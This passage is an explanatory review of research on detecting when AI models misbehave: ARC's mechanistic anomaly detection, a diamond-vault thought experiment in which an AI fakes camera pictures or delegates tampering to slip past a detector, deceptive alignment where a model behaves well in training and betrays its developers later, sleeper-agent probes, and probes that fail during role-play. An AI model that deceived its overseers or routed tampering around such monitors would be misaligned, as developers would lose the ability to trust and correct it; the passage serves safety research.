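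Others at ARC agreed with Matolcsi that the nanobot defence would probably cause a false alarm if the detector relied only on examples. But he expected constant false alarms, perhaps whenever a robber used a slightly different drill, while they expected them only in more outlandish situations. He doubted that this disagreement had a clear meaning, because nobody had a working algorithm. One of ARC's replies in 2025 listed false positives in mechanistic anomaly detection among the most serious objections.

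The missing definition matters because the ε algorithm's result depends on how the explanation divides the world into reasons. In the busy vault, "the AI stops a thief" has a probability of 0.0995. If the explanation treats the nanobot battle as an instance of this reason, the defence passes. If "the AI shoots down nanobots" is a separate reason, its probability on trusted data is close to 0, and the algorithm flags the defence, even though the event, the data and ε are the same. The false-alarm rate that Matolcsi and his colleagues disagreed about can't be calculated until somebody specifies how to make this division.

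### Safe distillation

Because it is unclear what should count as an anomaly, ARC often worked on an easier problem called safe distillation. This problem starts with a trusted model T, which gives good answers but needs a very long time to reason. Developers train a faster model U to give the same answers. U may be more capable than T, and it might behave well in training but act against its developers later. Here, an anomaly is any case in which U's answer differs from the answer T would give. The detector has to find these cases in about the time U takes, so it can't run T.

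This removes the philosophical difficulty, since T determines the answer in every case. The task also doesn't seem impossible, because U learned to solve the same problems and so should contain enough information to predict T's answers. According to Matolcsi, the rough plan was to find parts of U that play the same role as parts of T and use them to predict T's answers.

He thinks this fails in the worst case. Let T be the minimax algorithm for chess, which examines every possible continuation and takes exponentially long, and let U be a strong neural network that picks moves quickly. They often choose the same move, but it is hard to see how any part of U would correspond to a part of T's search. He is almost as pessimistic about realistic cases, in which U answers at once while T writes out long reasoning, searches the web or consults people. The chess example is convincing against a method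 that has to work for every T and U. His pessimism about realistic cases is a judgement about what researchers will be able to find, and two language models with similar training may have much more in common than a chess network and minimax.

### Detecting tampering by its fragility

ARC's later proposal for handling new but harmless events relies on a difference between defending a diamond and faking a picture of one. If tampering is only half finished, the sensors usually disagree.

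| Actions the AI carries out | Defence: lock the door, call a guard | Tampering: fake the first camera's picture, fake the second camera's picture |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Both cameras show the diamond | Both cameras show the diamond |
| Only one | Both cameras show the same thing, with or without the diamond | One camera shows the diamond and the other an empty pedestal |
| Neither | Both cameras show an empty pedestal | Both cameras show an empty pedestal |

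A detector could use the predictor to check what would happen if the AI carried out only some of its actions. If any subset of them would make the cameras disagree, the plan probably involves tampering. The nanobot defence would pass this test, since half a swarm would either save the diamond or lose it, and the cameras would agree in both cases. Matolcsi calls the idea clever and thinks it may sometimes be useful, but he has four doubts about it.

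**Its link to explanations is weak.** Nobody at ARC had worked out how to delete parts of a plan written in the AI's own internal language. One could make crude deletions, or add noise to the activations and watch for signs of tampering. Matolcsi supports such experiments, but they don't need a theory of heuristic explanations. He also never understood how deleting part of an explanation would work. For example, an honest defence also relies on gravity being constant, and it's unclear what the cameras would show if one deleted that assumption.

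**The number of subsets grows exponentially.** A plan with 40 actions has about 1.1 trillion subsets. Matolcsi isn't very worried about this, because an efficient search would probably find an inconsistent subset without trying them all.

The AI can delegate the tampering by hiring people, or building another AI, to fake both cameras' pictures. If it takes that single action, both cameras show the diamond, and otherwise both show an empty pedestal. ARC's answer, as Matolcsi understands it, is to delete parts of the explanation, such as "the hired people will fake the second camera's picture". That brings back the problem of explanations that refer to goals.

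Suppose a thief tries to steal the diamond and fake the cameras' pictures, and the AI defends the diamond and each camera. If the AI carried out only half of its defensive actions, the thief would manage to fake some of the pictures but not others, and the pictures would disagree. The detector would then flag an honest defence. According to Matolcsi, ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no solution.

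The last two doubts seem the most serious because they involve ordinary situations and both kinds of error. Delegation leads to a miss, while a thief who tampers leads to a false alarm. Matolcsi warns that he may have misunderstood the proposal, and that a better version may delete parts of explanations in a way he did not understand.

### An AI that changes its behaviour

Christiano also hoped to detect an AI that behaves well in training for strategic reasons and then betrays its developers, a problem known as deceptive alignment. He imagines a model that wants to produce paperclips. In training, it predicts videos accurately to survive. Once deployed, it makes false predictions to help a robot rebellion. Both behaviours use the same parts of the network, but the predictions vary for different reasons. In training, they vary because the model's beliefs about the videos vary, while its decision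 to be honest stays fixed. After deployment, they vary because of what the model is trying to achieve.

Matolcsi doubts that this difference is enough. One can say that the betrayal happens for the *usual* reason, since the model always does whatever will gain it the most power in the long run. The model may also have committed small acts of sabotage during training, so the trusted data might already contain the bad mechanism.

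Christiano had answered a similar objection from Varma in 2022. Suppose the model always considers whether to tell the truth and, in training, always decides to do so. Then a simpler sub-explanation, in which the decision is fixed at "tell the truth", fits the trusted data just as well. The detector flags any output that at least one such explanation doesn't cover, so it flags a lie even though the broader explanation, that the model does whatever gains power, would cover it.

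This answers the claim that betrayal happens for the usual reason, provided the language of explanations lets one fix the decision in this way. It doesn't deal with sabotage in the trusted data unless that sabotage is rarer than ε. Using the least favourable explanation also has a drawback. An explanation that holds "nobody comes" fixed fits the quiet vault very well, so the step that catches the lie also flags the case where a thief comes and is stopped.

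Detection may also come too late. If the detector flags a case in time, people can shut the system down and retrain it on that case. Christiano notes that this may not be enough if even a brief shutdown would be disastrous, or if people can't work out the right answer for the flagged case.

### ARC's position in 2026

ARC has since made mechanistic anomaly detection less central to its plans. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), which gives one researcher's personal views, lists it as an optional part of the agenda. He writes that it would solve deceptive alignment if it worked, but that nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. He can't explain how it would work and doesn't think anyone else at ARC can either. Many of his colleagues remain optimistic about it, but they are concentrating on explaining why models perform well.

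The main plan is now to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe, and then train it to make that estimate small. The estimates have to be "mechanistic", meaning they never assume that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour seen so far. The same ARC post illustrates this with the task of estimating an average over the numbers up to 2³⁰ (about a billion), where each number counts as +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number.

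Suppose you check 100 of 2³⁰ numbers, each +1 or −1, and find 60 with +1 and 40 with −1, a surplus of 20. Ordinary sampling estimates the average of all the numbers as 20/100 = 0.2. A mechanistic estimator starts from a heuristic argument that the two values are equally common and the numbers are unrelated, so checking some numbers doesn't change its estimate for the rest. It estimates the average as 20/2³⁰, or about 0.00000002, and the true average is very close to 0. Similarly, a hundred good answers from an AI that might behave well only while people are watching would be no evidence about its next answer.

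Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. ARC is betting that everything a computation does has a good explanation, and that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the behaviour. He thinks the first is very likely and gives the second less than even odds. He still believes that explanations will make it possible to train an AI on the causes of what people observe, which was the purpose of mechanistic anomaly detection. But ARC hasn't spent much time on this recently, because he expects the main bottleneck to be finding explanations at all. In the discussion under the piece, he says that ARC can't yet fully explain even the simplest networks.

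The new plan partly avoids having to define a normal reason. Christiano suggests asking the estimator how likely it is that an investigation of an incident would find something horribly wrong. That probability should jump when an AI starts trying to take over, but it might not if the AI could also fool the investigation, as a thief can fool the cameras. He suggests imagining a large investigation with all AI systems shut down, which he thinks would get most of what people want. Beyond that, he writes, researchers will have to return to the philosophical work of referring to the causes of observations and not just the observations.

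### Test problems that need no theory of explanation

Researchers can study detectors without waiting for a definition, as long as they know which mechanism produced each output. The simplest way to do this is to build a backdoor into a model, which makes it behave differently when its input contains a secret trigger. The detector gets clean data and has to recognise inputs that set off the backdoor. In its post, the Alignment Research Center adds that the defender should have to commit to a detection method before the attacker chooses the backdoor. Mark Xu explained to a commenter that this prevents the defender from memorising the bad inputs. Christiano expects recognising these inputs to be much easier than finding a backdoor without seeing the trigger.

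Backdoors are artificial, so he also suggests cases where a model can produce the same output through two natural mechanisms. A character in a story may give a wrong answer because the model doesn't know the right one, or because the model represents the character as ignorant. A model asked whether at least one of two statements is true may say "yes" because it accepts the first or because it accepts the second. A detector trained only on examples of one mechanism should flag the other.

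These tests show whether a detector notices a change of mechanism, but not whether it tolerates a harmless one. In the second example, accepting the other statement is an equally good reason to say "yes", so a detector that passed the test would be flagging a harmless change, as in the case of the stopped thief. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* discusses the separate question of whether an efficient method can always tell two mechanisms apart.

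## Experiments with detectors that read a network's activations

To study a change of mechanism, researchers can train a language model to answer the same questions in two ways. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) did this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* with 12 sets of questions that have two possible answers, such as yes and no. They trained the model to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to follow a faulty rule when it contained "Bob". For example, when the question is whether a city is in the northern hemisphere, Bob's rule is to answer yes if the city lies east of Greenwich, which is right for Paris but wrong for New York. The researchers fine-tuned eight existing models on each set, producing 96 "quirky" models.

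People can usually check only easy cases, so the researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. In Alice's prompts, the true answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so the labels can't determine which of the two a probe learns. This ambiguity is a small version of the one between the direct translator and the human simulator.

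The best kind of probe had an average AUROC of 0.79 on Bob's hard questions. A probe trained on Bob's wrong labels got 0.53, and one trained on correct labels got 0.87 on Alice's hard questions, so the transferred probe closed about three quarters of the gap between those two scores. Probes on middle layers mostly tracked the truth, while probes on later layers sometimes tracked the model's wrong answer.

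Mallen and colleagues also built an anomaly detector:

1. Train a probe on every layer to predict the right answer to Alice's easy questions.
2. For each prompt, list the outputs of all these probes.
3. Score a new prompt by the Mahalanobis distance of its list from the lists for Alice's easy prompts.

The detector was trained without any prompts containing "Bob". It had to distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions, so it couldn't rely on difficulty alone. The best versions had an average AUROC of 0.95 and were nearly perfect on almost all the tasks where the model had clearly learned to behave differently for Bob.

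### What happened when the names varied

A detector could have scored perfectly by noticing the name in each prompt, because every trusted prompt contained "Alice" and every anomalous one contained "Bob". It wouldn't need to have seen "Bob" before, because when all the trusted prompts contain the same name, the activations that record the name barely vary, and any other name would produce a very high Mahalanobis distance.

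Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, replaced the two names with 16 "Alice-like" and 16 "Bob-like" ones. The trusted data were easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, and the test data were hard questions with twelve other names of each kind. A detector therefore had to flag the Bob-like names without flagging unfamiliar Alice-like names on unfamiliar questions, which tested whether it could ignore harmless changes as well as detect harmful ones.

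On Mistral 7B, the extra names made detection using activations and the Mahalanobis distance worse on many tasks, often by a lot. Detection improved only on modular addition. EleutherAI, the research organisation behind both papers, had expected a smaller effect on its original method, because a probe that predicts the answer should not depend on the name in the prompt. In a blog post from an earlier stage of the project, it reported that this method also did significantly worse.

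Some of the original success therefore probably came from a surface cue. We can't tell how much from the size of the drop, because the models now had to learn the faulty rule from many names, and some may have learned it less cleanly. But the result is a reason to be suspicious of high scores on any test where one visible feature marks all the anomalies. If every burglar in the vault's test footage wore a mask, a detector could get a perfect score by looking for masks and then miss a burglar dressed as a guard.

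Varying the names doesn't remove the problem completely. To apply Bob's rule, the model must represent which group a name belongs to, and a detector can read that representation without using any information about how the model reaches its answer. This seems to happen with Mistral on modular addition. The model barely learned to behave differently for Bob-like names, yet a detector separated the two groups with an AUROC of 1.000.

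### Which detectors worked

Johnston and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B and tested detectors in two settings. In the online setting, a detector learns only from trusted prompts and has to flag an anomaly the first time one appears. In the offline setting, it also gets the test prompts, without labels showing which are anomalous. EleutherAI notes that the offline setting may be easier here because Bob has a single faulty strategy, so the test data contain many examples of the same anomaly. The offline setting would lose this advantage if every anomaly were of a new kind.

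The detectors used several kinds of features. Some were taken directly from the activations or from a sparse autoencoder. Others came from attribution patching, which estimates how much the model's preference for "yes" over "no" would change if part of its computation were replaced with an average value. These features are closer to a description of the mechanism than the activations are. The experiments also included a probe trained to recognise common misconceptions, and a test of how much the model's answer shifts when the prompt suggests that the answer is no.

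The scores included the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor, which compares the density of trusted examples around a new point with their density around its neighbours. The best offline score, quantum entropy, gives extra weight to distance along a direction in which the test prompts vary much more than the trusted ones. The table shows the AUROC for quantum entropy when applied to activations and combined across layers.

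| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, subtraction, multiplication | 1.000 on each | 1.000 on each |
| Modular addition | 1.000 | 1.000 (rule not learned) |
| Squaring | 1.000 | not reported |
| City population | 0.538 | 1.000 |
| Sentiment of a review | 0.789 | 0.975 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.571 (rule not learned) | 0.814 |
| Science questions | 0.386 (rule not learned) | 0.637 |
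| Hemisphere of a city | 0.622 (rule not learned) | 1.000 |
| Average | 0.791 | 0.936 |

Llama's scores were below 0.8 on every task that wasn't arithmetic. However, the averages include three tasks on which a model never properly learned the faulty rule, so there was no anomaly to detect, although the paper says the researchers excluded such cases. Without those tasks, Llama's average is 0.904. On the five tasks that both models learned, the averages are 0.865 for Llama and 0.995 for Mistral, and the whole difference comes from the city population and sentiment tasks.

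Johnston and colleagues wonder whether detection gets harder as models train on more text, since Llama is the more capable of the two models. They leave this to further experiments, and two tasks on two models are very weak evidence for a trend. But the detectors did fail on the city population task. Almost all of them remained close to chance, even though Llama had learned to apply Bob's rule, which is to answer yes if the city is in one of the ten most populous countries.

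Detection was harder online. The best average was 0.852 on Mistral, using features from attribution patching, and 0.762 on Llama, using activations. No detector was good on every task. On the task of judging whether one sentence implies another, the local outlier factor got 0.513 on Mistral's activations and 0.957 on its attribution features. On sentiment, it got 0.658 on activations and 0.432 on attribution features, which is worse than guessing. Combining the two kinds of features didn't help on average.

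The methods also provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. Across tasks and layers, the Mahalanobis distance on activations had a correlation of 0.97 with the local outlier factor and 0.99 with a count of sparse autoencoder features that had never been active on trusted data, so these three detectors were largely finding the same differences. The Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of only 0.60 with an attribution detector.

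Mistral's AUROC on the sentence task was 0.814. If the scores of normal and anomalous cases both follow bell curves of the same width, a detector with that AUROC catches about one anomaly in seven at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

The researchers also measured performance separately on questions where Bob's rule happens to give the right answer and questions where it gives the wrong one. On Mistral, the best offline detector scored 0.926 on the first group and 0.964 on the second. This is a success for mechanistic anomaly detection, because the model is using the faulty rule in both cases, but if the detector were used to check whether answers are right, its flags on the first group would be false alarms.

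The blog post also reports an experiment on images altered slightly to fool an image classifier (adversarial images). The Mahalanobis distance on activations detected them with an AUROC of around 0.8 in a standard classifier, but did no better than chance in a classifier trained to resist such images. Attribution features did slightly better than chance in the resistant classifier. Training can also weaken the kind of signals these detectors rely on, so a detector's score on one network may not hold after the network is retrained.

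### Measurement tampering

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, published by Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues in 2023, more closely resembles the vault example. It uses generated stories with questions about them. As Johnston and colleagues describe it, each story comes with the truth and a measurement produced by a fallible rule. Researchers may train on a trusted set of measurements known to be right. They must then identify false measurements in a test set where the measurement and the truth can differ, much as a camera can show a diamond that isn't there.

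Mallen and colleagues next experimented with quirky models, which they fine-tuned on both right and wrong answers. They argue that this makes their setting a better analogy for supervising a capable AI than the 2023 benchmark, where nobody had trained the model to know the truth. Johnston and colleagues then moved further towards detection, aiming to flag faulty behaviour rather than train it out of the model.

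In 2024, researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, built simple probes to catch "sleeper agents", models trained to behave badly when a trigger appears. Johnston and colleagues adapted this method to detect misconceptions, but their probe averaged only 0.642 on Mistral, much worse than the method did in its original setting. It's unclear whether the drop came from the change in target, since a model that follows a faulty rule may look different inside from one that deceives, or from training the probe on misconceptions instead of deception.

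### Truth probes on new tasks

The experiments with quirky models test whether a probe still works when the speaker or difficulty changes but the subject stays the same. Probes have more trouble when the subject changes. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether a language model's own answer is correct. They used three models with up to about eight billion parameters and seven collections of questions, including general knowledge, biology and arithmetic. Probes transferred fairly well among the three collections of factual questions. Transfer to or from the biology and mathematics questions mostly failed.

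To find out why, they compared the probes' weight vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Most pairs were below 0.5. The word *orthogonal* in the title is too strong, because a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, and two random directions in a space of 3,584 activations would typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in magnitude. Low similarity also doesn't by itself mean that two probes disagree. If two activations always have the same value, a probe that reads only the first gives the same answers as a probe that reads only the second, although their weight vectors are perpendicular.

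The transfer tests are therefore the stronger evidence. Azizian and colleagues also trained probes on every collection except the one they tested, and performance still dropped substantially. A single probe trained on all seven collections performed nearly as well as a specialised probe for each. Ying and colleagues similarly found that, across five kinds of truth, a probe trained on every domain worked on all of them. A linear probe seems able to cover many kinds of question at once, as long as each kind is in the training data.

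Later work has found even lower similarities. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) compares directions for correct answers on school science questions, high-school biology questions, and questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. Across five models, no pair of directions had a cosine above 0.31, and most were between −0.17 and 0.17. If a model used one general representation of correctness, the three directions should have been closely aligned.

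A probe can also fail on harder questions about the same subject. Poulis and colleagues extended their statements about cities to ones that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille." A probe trained on two-city lists had an AUROC of 0.57 on five-city lists, while a probe trained on the longer lists got 0.82. The model's activations therefore contained information that the first probe didn't find. With longer arithmetic expressions, even probes trained on the same task often did poorly. The model may not have worked out the answer, or may have stored it in a form that a linear probe can't read, so these errors can't be attributed to the mapping alone, as the errors on city lists can.

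Small changes in wording also affect probes. Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement. For simple facts, the truth directions found with the question were almost perpendicular to those found without it, and probes trained without the question lost much of their accuracy in some layers. But probes trained with such instructions on one-step arithmetic transferred perfectly to simple facts, better than probes trained without them. The researchers tested only models with two to nine billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

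### Truth and the expected answer

The quirky models showed that a probe trained on Alice's prompts could have learned either the truth or the model's answer. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports a clear case of a probe learning the wrong one. Its experiments include models that answer an ally truthfully but often deceive a rival. In conversations with an ally, the true answer is also the answer the model is supposed to give. A probe trained only on those conversations had an AUROC near 0 when the two answers differed, while a probe trained on both kinds had an AUROC near 1.

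So the truth was still readable from the activations, but the training data had failed to pick it out. The two probes were almost identical in the early layers, with cosines of 0.95 or more, but diverged in the deeper ones, with cosines between about 0.40 and 0.58. An AUROC near 0 could also have meant that there was only one direction, whose meaning reversed when there was a rival. The paper concludes that the directions are different because the deep probes were roughly 57 degrees apart in one layer. It also warns that a cosine between weight vectors does not directly measure this confusion.

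This is the human simulator problem in a real network, although the rival concept is simpler. Neither high accuracy on the ally conversations nor an ensemble of probes trained on those conversations would have revealed the problem.

### Changes during a conversation

A mapping can also stop working while the model and the subject stay the same. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) used yes-or-no questions to train a probe on the activations of Gemma 3, a Google model with 27 billion parameters. They showed the model each question with both possible answers and measured how much higher the probe scored the factual answer than the other one. The sum of these margins over all questions is positive when the probe favors the factual answers overall and negative when it favors the wrong ones.

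The researchers first told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should give the opposite of every real answer. Within a few exchanges, the probe's margin on ordinary science questions became negative. The probe had probably learned something like "the answer that is appropriate here", which is normally the true one. So the researchers added opposite-day prompts to the training data, and the resulting probe worked in both settings.

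This stronger probe still failed in longer conversations, including one about whether the model is conscious and another in which the model came to describe itself as a god. By the end, the probe scored factual answers to questions about the conversation's topic below non-factual ones. It's debatable which answer to a question like "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences) is factual, which is partly why the researchers included the conversation about being a god. The same reversal occurred when they replayed a conversation that a different model had written. A science-fiction story that the prompt clearly presented as a story had a much weaker effect. The researchers suggest that the model's representations may change as it takes on a role.

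The most important result for checking a probe is that it continued to work on general questions. An engineer might test a probe in the middle of a conversation by asking whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and the probe would pass while still being wrong about the subject under discussion. To catch the failure, the engineer would have to ask about that subject, where the right answers are often what the engineer wants to find out.

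### Can we predict when a probe will fail?

In Azizian and colleagues' experiments, probes with more similar weight vectors did better on each other's tasks, with a correlation of 0.59. Similarity therefore accounts for only about a third of the variation in performance. It also doesn't help much to predict whether a probe will work on a new task, because measuring it requires a second probe trained on that task, and anyone with the labels to train the second probe could just use it instead.

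In a two-dimensional picture of the activations, Azizian and colleagues found that most tasks formed separate clusters, though similar factual tasks were partly mixed. Tasks were much easier to tell apart than right and wrong answers. A distance-based detector might therefore warn engineers that a probe has reached a new task, and the warnings might roughly match the cases where the probe fails. Azizian and colleagues didn't test a detector on these clusters.

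Some types of probe also fail more predictably than others. Mallen and colleagues tried two methods that learn mostly without labels, by looking for a direction along which a statement and its negation get opposite values. How well these methods did on the training distribution was a good predictor of how well they did on Bob's hard questions. Ordinary supervised probes did better on average but were much less predictable. A developer might reasonably prefer a less accurate method if its failures show up in testing, but the two methods already scored low on the training distribution.

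### Using a known mechanism to predict errors

The best evidence that errors under distribution shift can be predicted comes from Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They find the mechanism a model uses when it answers correctly, then check whether it uses the same one on a new prompt. This is close to mechanistic anomaly detection, except that researchers have to know the mechanism beforehand.

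One of their tasks is to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that doesn't repeat. Earlier research had found that models solve this by working out whether the answer is the first or the second name. Huang and colleagues' main method, counterfactual simulation, uses interchange interventions as follows:

1. Use distributed alignment search on ordinary prompts to find the activations that store "first" or "second".
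2. Run the model on the new prompt and record its activations there. In this example, they should mean "first".
3. Copy these activations into runs on prompts that the model is known to answer correctly, such as one about Anna and Ben.
4. Check whether the output changes as the coarse model predicts. Here it should be "Anna", whichever name was right before.

If the copied activations work in many different prompts, the model probably computed the variable in its usual way, and its answer to the new prompt gets a high score. Value probing, which takes less compute, trains a classifier to read the variable's value from the activations and uses the classifier's confidence as the score. Neither method needs examples of wrong answers.

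Huang and colleagues tested detectors that read activations on five tasks, mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They changed each task in two ways that should not affect the right answer, such as adding typing errors or translating names. In one task, where the model decides whether a price lies between two limits, they replaced the dollar sign with a lira sign. The test sets contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

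| Price task | Ordinary prompts | Lira sign |
|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence in its first output tokens | 0.793 | 0.631 |
| Ordinary probe on the prompt's last token | 0.955 | 0.627 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.907 | 0.856 |

Of the three methods, the ordinary probe did best on familiar prompts and worst on unfamiliar ones. Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten changes and improved the average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. The researchers conclude that features the model uses to produce its answer are more reliable under such changes than features that only correlate with correct answers.

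The advantage depends on understanding the task. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, the researchers could specify only the mechanism for choosing among the options. On ordinary MMLU prompts, counterfactual simulation scored 0.785, slightly below the 0.810 for the model's confidence. It also takes more compute, because each new prompt requires many extra runs of the model. High interchange intervention accuracy doesn't guarantee a useful signal either. Some activations in early layers strongly affected the output but predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not its final answer is right.

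The changes were also mild. None altered the task itself, so the coarse model still described the right way to solve it, and on most tasks the network still answered most prompts correctly. A new kind of burglary, however, might require a different coarse model.

Another difficulty is that step 4 requires knowing what the copied activations should mean. Researchers can infer this from the model's own answer to the new prompt, but then a clear, wrong value will pass. For example, if the activations clearly mean "second" and the model answers "John", the two are consistent and the score is high. Researchers can instead work out the right value from the prompt, which catches the error but requires solving that part of the problem themselves. This is easy for names and prices, but in the vault it would require knowing where the diamond is.

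## Whether language models recognise the limits of their own concepts

The checks described so far all examine a model from outside. A language model might also check itself, by replying that a concept doesn't fit instead of giving a verdict. That would need no separate detector or trusted dataset, but the model would have to recognise the problem and then report it.

This could involve any of three abilities. Suppose someone asks a model whether the diamond is safe.

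- The camera has been off for an hour. The model should recognise that a fact is missing.
- The vault holds two diamonds, and the person hasn't said which one they mean. The model should recognise that the question is underspecified.
- It is midnight, and the machine from the earlier example has vaporised the diamond until morning. The model has every relevant fact and the question is clear, but "safe" doesn't fit the case. This is concept failure.

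Concept failure matters most for a concept mapping, but most experiments test for missing facts.

### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Some language models have internal features that track whether a name is familiar. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked two small Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, songs and cities. They called an entity known if the model got at least two facts right, and unknown if it got all of them wrong. They applied sparse autoencoders to the activations at the end of each name and looked for features that were active almost only on known names or almost only on unknown ones.

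The best components worked for all four types of entity. An unknown-entity component was active on "Michael Joordan" and on the invented film "20 Angry Men", while a known-entity component was active on the real names. The researchers then asked the smaller model 100 questions about unknown entities. The model declined to answer almost every time when they strengthened the unknown-entity component, and much less often when they removed that component from the model's weights. Strengthening the known-entity component made the model invent facts about a player who doesn't exist.

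The strengthening was about twice the size of the normal activations, so it shows what the component can do but not how much it usually does. Removing the component gives better evidence that the model uses it. Effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

Ferrando and colleagues warn that this ability may be specific to recalling facts and needn't imply other kinds of self-knowledge. This seems right, because "diamond", "machine" and "midnight" are all familiar words, so a familiarity signal would not flag the vaporised diamond.

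### Stated confidence

The simplest way to find out whether a model lacks a fact is to ask how confident it is. Its stated confidence is calibrated if, for example, 80% of its answers given with 80% confidence are right. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues measured a model's confidence by the probability it gave to words such as "True". *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reports that they found larger models reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions.

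The confidence that models state in words has been less reliable. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), chat models with three to nine billion parameters report near-maximum confidence over 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. The spread of their token probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones substantially better, so these models contain useful information about their errors that their stated confidence leaves out.

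A model's stated confidence also depends on how the request is worded. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) compared several ways of asking for confidence, such as a number between 0 and 1 or between 0 and 10, and found that larger models gave more stable answers. But a model that gives stable answers can still be overconfident.

*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) offers the explanation that models have learned how people express confidence, but not how often people are right when they do. It is a position paper arguing for a rival kind of model, though *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* reports a similar interpretation of earlier experiments. The position paper also notes that where a model's self-assessment is informative on familiar data, it gets worse under distribution shift, which is a problem for using it to detect such shifts.

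### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces confident falsehoods to two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate a large body of text, and the paper shows that this produces errors even if the text contains none.

The proof turns generating text into a yes-or-no task. Take a mixture of half valid texts and half random errors, and ask which texts are valid. Any language model can do this if we count a text as valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where E is the set of plausible errors. If V is the set of valid texts, then

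err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's outputs that are errors, and err_iiv is its error rate on the yes-or-no task of judging whether a text is valid. δ measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the texts above the threshold and how often those texts occur in the training distribution.

If a person never appears in the training text, a model has no information about their birthday and gives each date a probability of 1/365. One date is right and 364 are wrong, so the threshold is 1/364. Every date falls below it, and the model therefore classifies them all as errors, including the true one. The true date makes up half of the mixture, so misclassifying it makes err_iiv 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The bound is therefore 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%, which is almost the same as the model's actual error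 rate of 364/365.

A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors. If the training text always gives a date, δ is 1 for this model, so the bound allows it. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the claim that hallucination is inevitable. But pretraining pushes δ towards 0, because a model with a nonzero δ could fit the text better by scaling some of its probabilities up or down.

For facts that follow no pattern, the error rate depends on how many of them appear only once in the training data. This uses an idea of Alan Turing's, that the share of observations seen exactly once estimates the chance that the next one will be new. If N is the number of training examples and sr is the share of them whose fact appears once, then with 99% probability

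err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. With 364 wrong dates, sr at 20% and δ at 0, this guarantees an error rate of about 18% for 100 million examples, but only about 8% for a million.

Later training could teach the model to abstain, but most tests discourage it. Under ordinary grading, a right answer scores 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. A guess with any chance of being right therefore beats abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded this way. They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for an error. A guess with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

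p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With t at 0.75 an error costs 3 points, so a guess that is 60% likely to be right has an expected score of −0.6.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a revised version of the work that *Nature* published in 2026, tested this on four leading models from 2025 using 4,326 short factual questions. It also tested a simple remedy, in which a model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. The percentages below are calculated from the published scores and may be off by a point because of rounding.

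| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right with remedy | Wrong with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 61 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 42 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 20 |

The remedy cut GPT-5's wrong answers by about two thirds, but a leaderboard that counts only right answers would rank the improved version lower. Claude Opus 4.5 came last on accuracy even though it gave fewer wrong answers than GPT-5 or Grok 4.

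The researchers then put the grading rule in the question. The models abstained more when the penalty for errors was larger, but not enough. With a 3-point penalty, all four scored below zero, so under 75% of the answers they gave were right. With a 9-point penalty, all four still scored below zero, so under 90% were right.

These results show that common grading methods penalise a remedy for guessing. They don't show how much of the guessing comes from grading, since developers also train on other signals. Newer models don't always abstain more. Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often on factual questions than Mythos 5 did, according to its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026). It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is about the same.

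All of this concerns missing facts, but concept failure consists of edge cases, such as a photo containing both a dog and a cat. The mathematics assumes that every text is either valid or an error, and Kalai and colleagues say in the 2026 version that it doesn't settle such cases.

### Unanswerable questions

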